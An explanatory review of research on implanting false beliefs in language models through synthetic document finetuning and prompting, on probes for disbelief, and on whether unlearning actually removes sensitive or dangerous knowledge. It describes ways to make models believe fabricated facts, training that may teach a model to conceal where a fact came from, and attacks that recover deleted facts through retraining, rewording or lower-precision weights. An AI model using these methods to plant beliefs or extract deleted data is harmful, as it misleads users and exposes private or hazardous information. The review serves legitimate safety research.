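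To challenge each implanted falsehood, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the falsehood, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. One falsehood was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. When told to answer from first principles, the finetuned model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered that it had failed.

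Under these challenges, models often abandoned facts given in a prompt but mostly kept facts learned through finetuning, except egregiously false ones. For example, the model finetuned on the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

To check whether the finetuned model was only pretending to believe what it had been taught, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a fact was true. The original model kept up the pretense on plain questions but often dropped the fact when asked to scrutinize its reasoning. It also dropped many of the subtle errors and earlier events when a false answer would cause real harm, while the finetuned model was much more likely to keep them.

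A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, here to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most falsehoods introduced by prompting or finetuning as true, and the facts they replaced as false. But the model abandoned the prompted falsehoods when challenged, so passing this test is not good evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The probes tested for any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. They detected most of the falsehoods, but among the finetuned ones they missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a statement, because the probe seems to have relied partly on an incidental feature of the generated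 documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise.

### Belief without weighing the evidence

A belief can be deep by this measure without being rational. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model, when asked directly, could tell from it that the documents were false. It also made no difference whether the claims were attributed to respected institutions, invented ones or none.

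A rational reader would discount a document labelled as false. The ideal reasoner that Hase and colleagues describe weighs each new fact by the evidence for it, but document finetuning seems to work mainly through repetition in varied and consistent contexts. Adding a source to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem of missing context.

### Right answers or a changed model

These results complicate the ranking of methods. MeLLo and in-context editing did better than locate-and-edit methods on the consequences of a fact, and Slocum and colleagues' prompted models also beat AlphaEdit on indirect tasks. But when challenged, the prompted models abandoned their facts, while finetuned models kept most of theirs. A model can therefore draw the right consequences from a fact it will soon abandon, so doing so is not enough to show a change of belief.

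Which method is better depends on what the user needs. A company whose prices have changed needs correct answers. An external memory can provide them, and staff can update the memory in minutes. A researcher may instead want to know how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. If the model treats that claim as something it was prompted to say, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it believed the claim.

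Robustness is not always desirable. The main comparison used only false claims, so a model that kept one when challenged was persisting in an error. A true correction would fit better with the rest of what the model has learned and might hold more easily. The plausibility results suggest this, but Hase's earlier finding that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than planting falsehoods suggests the opposite.

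Prompting can sometimes produce strong belief. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about research from 2027 showing that advanced language models should count as moral persons. The model came to believe this quite deeply, but it also tended to believe it strongly when the fact was only in the prompt. The research is set in the future, so nothing in the model's training data directly contradicted it.

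Contrary evidence can also weaken a belief implanted by finetuning. When Slocum and colleagues gave finetuned models a web search result containing the true account, belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. A search result containing the false account had a similar effect on the original model, which suggests that these models defer to whatever authoritative text they are given. An agent that searches the web could therefore lose an implanted belief while working.

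### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document finetuning needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. In their method, prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning, each training example puts a fact between the markers, followed by a document that assumes it is true. After training on thousands of facts, the model should treat a new fact between the markers as something it already knows.

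Their belief rate counts a response only if the model acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and to 0.86 with 10,000. The starting rate is low partly because the definition is strict. In a separate test, the original model went along with 30% of the facts, but it avoided citing the prompt for only 8% of them.

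The trained model's belief was weaker when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the fact. It held its position in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Finetuning on the individual fact still did better. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning its source. This raised the rate from 47% to 55%, but it may have taught the model to hide the source rather than believe the fact.

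They therefore looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a tool that translates hidden states into words. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten most prominent at each layer, just after the model read the fact. The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After prompt-conditioned training (without the reinforcement learning), the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

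That looks like belief, but the training also reduced these signs for false statements outside the markers, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the change may be a general loss of sensitivity to falsehood. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts after training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it usually cited the prompt.

### Side effects of document finetuning

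Training on thousands of documents about one subject can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, a finetuned model could work the drug into the story. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this. Starting each document with a marker also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that marker. Even so, the models mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

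The training also leaves internal traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal what a narrowly finetuned model has learned about. Slocum and colleagues found such traces even while their models processed unrelated web text, although the traces were weaker when the training data was more varied. When researchers use document finetuning to build test models with hidden flaws, these traces can make the flaws artificially easy to find.

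A more worrying side effect is that the model becomes more likely to treat invented things as real. Using a test devised by Peter Nutter and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After document finetuning on a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343. Confidence in real things stayed high, and general ability tests showed no clear damage. Prompt-conditioned training raised the average less, to 0.116.

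Sutradhar and Roger also cite Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (May 2026) as evidence that the method can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact. So an edit can implant a deep belief and still disturb unrelated knowledge.

### Edits in models that reason at length

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which gives them more opportunity to reject an edit. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested editing methods on Vision-R1, a reasoning model that accepts images. In one case, the edit labels an image of the Central Library at UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. A common test for such edits feeds the model the desired answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece. The model scores almost perfectly on this test, which skips its reasoning.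 When it generates freely, it writes out reasoning that identifies the library, points out the conflict and rejects the edit.

Huang and colleagues therefore counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning explicitly relied on the edited fact. For one editor, this score and the usual one differed by as much as 99 percentage points. In-context editing succeeded 57.2% of the time when a new image was compatible with the edit, but only 10.8% of the time when the image contradicted it. If the image shows a different building, the model is arguably right to reject the edit.

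Vision-R1 failed in a more basic way after ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (an editor that trains a separate copy of some weights). None of its outputs kept the required format of reasoning followed by an answer. LoRA itself probably didn't cause this, since the models Slocum and colleagues trained with it still reasoned after document finetuning that mixed in a great deal of ordinary text.

The measure in *CRANE* would also reward a response that cites the supplied fact as its basis, which Sutradhar and Roger would count as a failure. Naming the source is useful to a user who wants correct and traceable answers, but if a researcher needs the model to believe the fact, it is a sign that the method has not worked.

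Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would undo document finetuning. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, two of them egregious, and told the model to think critically and look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it repeated itself. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to belief. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

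Unlike Vision-R1, Qwen3-32B was given no contrary evidence. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their firmly held beliefs. Future training may change that, which could make implanted facts harder to maintain.

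## Whether editing can remove knowledge

A model can treat an implanted fact as true and still hold the old one somewhere in its weights. This matters if the old fact is a person's home address or part of what someone would need to build a weapon, though it may not matter to someone who only wants new answers. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen knowledge.

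Removing a fact from a model is different from hiding it, and an ordinary edit may do neither. Removing a fact takes the information out of the weights, while hiding it makes the old answer hard to get by any method. An ordinary edit makes the model give a new answer when someone asks directly.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer, its weights should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

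$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning method and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger estimate the remaining information by trying to get the answer back.

### Consequences become leaks

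Suppose a model has learned that the novelist Orla Finch, an invented person, comes from Reykjavik. A developer edits the model so that it answers "unknown" when someone asks for Finch's birthplace. Two other questions could still give the city away:

- Which famous singer comes from the same city as Orla Finch? (Björk)
- Which parliament meets in Orla Finch's birthplace? (the Althing)

The answer "Björk" would show that an update to the birthplace had not reached this consequence. If the developer wanted to delete the birthplace instead, the same answer would leak information about it, even with perfect edit success on the direct question. Many failed ripple effects, however, produce noise rather than the old fact, and so do not reveal the deleted information.

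*Breaking Chains* (2024) tested unlearning on chained questions and found that existing methods struggled when the deleted fact was an intermediate link. Its remedy, MUNCH, lets the model refuse a chained question when its uncertainty is high, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. The paper also raises the question of how many links away from a fact unlearning should reach. For example, making the model also forget that Finch is Icelandic would better protect Finch's birthplace, but it would delete a fact that nobody asked to delete.

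### Getting deleted facts back

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested how well knowledge editing deletes information. They used ROME to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They counted a fact as recovered if it appeared among 20 candidate answers, because someone looking for a password could try each one.

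Attackers with access to the weights recovered 38% of the deleted facts from traces in the model's hidden states, and those without access recovered 29% by rewording the question. Extending the edit to erase the fact from the intermediate layers as well cut recovery from the hidden states to 2.4%, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge. But this defence worked less well against attacks it was not designed for. A separate defence against rewording helped only when the edit was strong enough to harm other knowledge.

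Deeb and Roger tried a different way to recover unlearned facts from Llama 3 8B. They made the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The 157 could not be inferred from the 628, so any that the model recovered must have remained in its weights.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three main unlearning methods: gradient difference, which trains against the unwanted facts while training normally on other text; RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen topics; and training on incorrect answers. For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method, provided that the unlearning had left other abilities nearly intact. This means the methods had mostly hidden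 the facts rather than removed them. Because the tests were multiple choice, guessing alone would earn some of that 88%, so the share of facts recovered is probably somewhat lower.

None of the three is a locate-and-edit method, although training on incorrect answers has much the same aim as an edit. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust for facts the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them may therefore overestimate how well unlearning works.

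### Chained questions in 2026

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editors with four unlearning methods and found that some editors suppressed knowledge from the original training well, although ROME and MEMIT could leave a model unusable. The *GONE* benchmark (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) added questions that require linking two or three real facts from Wikidata.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. In the first three columns of figures, 1 means the model's answers shared no words with the correct ones. Reversed questions give the object and ask for the subject. The last column measures how well the model still answered questions about facts it should have kept. Higher scores are better in all of these columns.

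| Method | Direct | Chained | Reversed | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.096 | 0.728 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.514 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.229 | 0.445 | 0.591 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.406 | 0.209 | 0.938 |
| ICU | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.679 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.698 |

The two editors, AlphaEdit and WISE, often leaked the unwanted answers on chained questions and damaged facts the model should have kept. NPO trains the model to make the unwanted answer less likely. NEDS, the study's own method, adds training on neighbouring facts to preserve them. NEDS leaked least on chained questions and damaged other facts only slightly, but it still revealed some answers when the question was reversed. ICU, which works through the prompt, leaked almost as little on chained questions, but it made the model refuse most questions and lose many of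 the facts it should have kept.

These scores depend only on the model's answers. A score of 1.000 means that the right words never appeared, which could happen because the model refused or wrote nonsense. It doesn't show that the fact was removed from the weights.

In the August 2026 benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. Their questions require six kinds of reasoning, including following a chain, as in MQuAKE, eliminating alternatives, and working backward from a consequence that turns out to be false. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy.

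Results on ordinary chains poorly predicted results on other kinds of question. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method cut accuracy by 63.5% on chains but by only 27.6% on backward reasoning. Another method made the model more accurate on some kinds of question than it was before unlearning.

The method that leaked least, averaged over all six kinds, was different for each model. Gradient ascent, which trains against the unwanted facts, cut accuracy by 70.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. PALU, which makes the model less certain of the first words of an answer, cut it by 62.9% on Qwen3-14B. Task vectors, which subtract the weight change that learning the material would produce, cut it by 59.0% on Qwen3-32B.

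Removing knowledge could severely damage a model's reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU left the model with 49.9% of its original score on a reasoning test. RMU preserved 99.2% but was much easier to reverse. It's unclear how much PALU made the model forget, because the paper's discussion reports 93.0% forgetting on this model, while the detailed results show 21.0% on direct questions.

Forgotten answers were also easy to recover. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, restored 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-hop answers that Llama-3.1-8B had lost through gradient ascent. Qian and colleagues tried three kinds of recovery on every model and method, and they recovered multi-hop answers at a higher rate than direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations.

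### Leaks from agents

Many models now work as agents, which search, use tools and write notes on the way to an answer. *K-Bench*, a September benchmark by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), looks for leaks in everything an agent writes or retrieves, rather than focusing on chained questions. The researchers trained three models on the personal details of 5,000 invented people, then tried to make the models forget 1,000 of those people. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the requested detail in its final answer to 15.2% of questions. The figure rose to 68.2% when the researchers also counted details in a summary they had asked it to write afterwards.

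They tested thirteen methods across several places where an agent might hold a secret, and also ran twenty published methods on details stored in the weights. None of the twenty demonstrably removed the details. The Mistral-7B agent had worked reliably before, but eleven of the twenty made it fail on at least half of the questions about either the people to forget or the people to keep. LAW, one of the twenty, is an editor that calculates its weight change directly, as ROME does. On a score combining forgetting, retained knowledge and a working agent, Mistral-7B got 0.341 with LAW and 0.486 unmodified.

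ECO was the most consistent of the thirteen, and it doesn't alter the weights. It detects questions about protected people and scrambles the name before the model processes it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut leaks of facts stored in the weights from 68.2% to 0.3% without affecting answers about other people. But when the details were in a database that the agent could query, ECO raised the agent's failure rate from 9% to 73%. Anyone who can run the model without ECO also has the original weights, which still contain every fact.

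The models in K-Bench learned the details through fine-tuning, so its results may overstate how well the methods work, for the reason Deeb and Roger gave. Changing the weights also may not be enough to prevent leaks. When the details were in the prompt or in documents the agent could search, K-Bench's Llama agent leaked them on 22% to 86% of questions, regardless of what its weights contained.

### When hiding is enough

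Hiding a fact can still be worthwhile. Retraining requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes the model, and a developer can restrict both. Someone who can only ask the model questions may need many attempts to extract the fact, which takes time and gives the developer a chance to notice. Yu and colleagues found that one method that trains a model to refuse resisted their extraction attempts, though they could not verify that the knowledge was gone.

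A single private fact also differs from a field of dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's attack needs other facts that the developer unlearned in the same way, and there may be none if one person asks a company to delete one address. An expert may also be able to rebuild a missing piece of a science from the rest, but nobody can work out an address from general knowledge. The standard for a private fact is strict, though, because, as Patil and colleagues point out, someone's phone number is hardly private if it appears in a short list of candidates.

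Defences have improved too, as the fall from 38% to 2.4% and the results for NEDS show. The case for editing is weakest for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't restrict retraining or recall the copies. For such models, one alternative aims to prevent the knowledge from forming, and another aims to bury it under something else.

### Filtering the training data

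Because a model can't reveal what it never learned, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out documents on biology with dangerous uses before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the main training documents. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, while the weaker one used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

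The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of these was circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same retraining did not restore the filtered knowledge.

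Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix an existing model, and retraining from scratch to delete one address would be far too expensive. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

Filtering pretraining data is imperfect as well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, so much of the ability remained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and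 found that the method worked at scale without perfectly labelled data.

### Overwriting with falsehoods

A developer could instead use synthetic document finetuning to teach a model plausible falsehoods about a dangerous subject. Anthropic's alignment team reported an early success in 2025. Models it trained on false information about hazardous topics almost always repeated it, even in response to prompts designed to get round safeguards.

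O'Brien and colleagues tried to build on this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include errors. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test, and that errors introduced one document at a time did not produce a coherent false belief.

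That second explanation fits the evidence from Slocum and colleagues, whose successful documents all described one consistent world. But even a firmly held falsehood doesn't show that the model has lost the truth. Deeb and Roger reversed the effects of training on incorrect answers, among other methods, and their retraining recovered correct answers that weren't in the retraining data. Unlike filtering, overwriting would also give a confident false answer to a student or doctor with an honest question.
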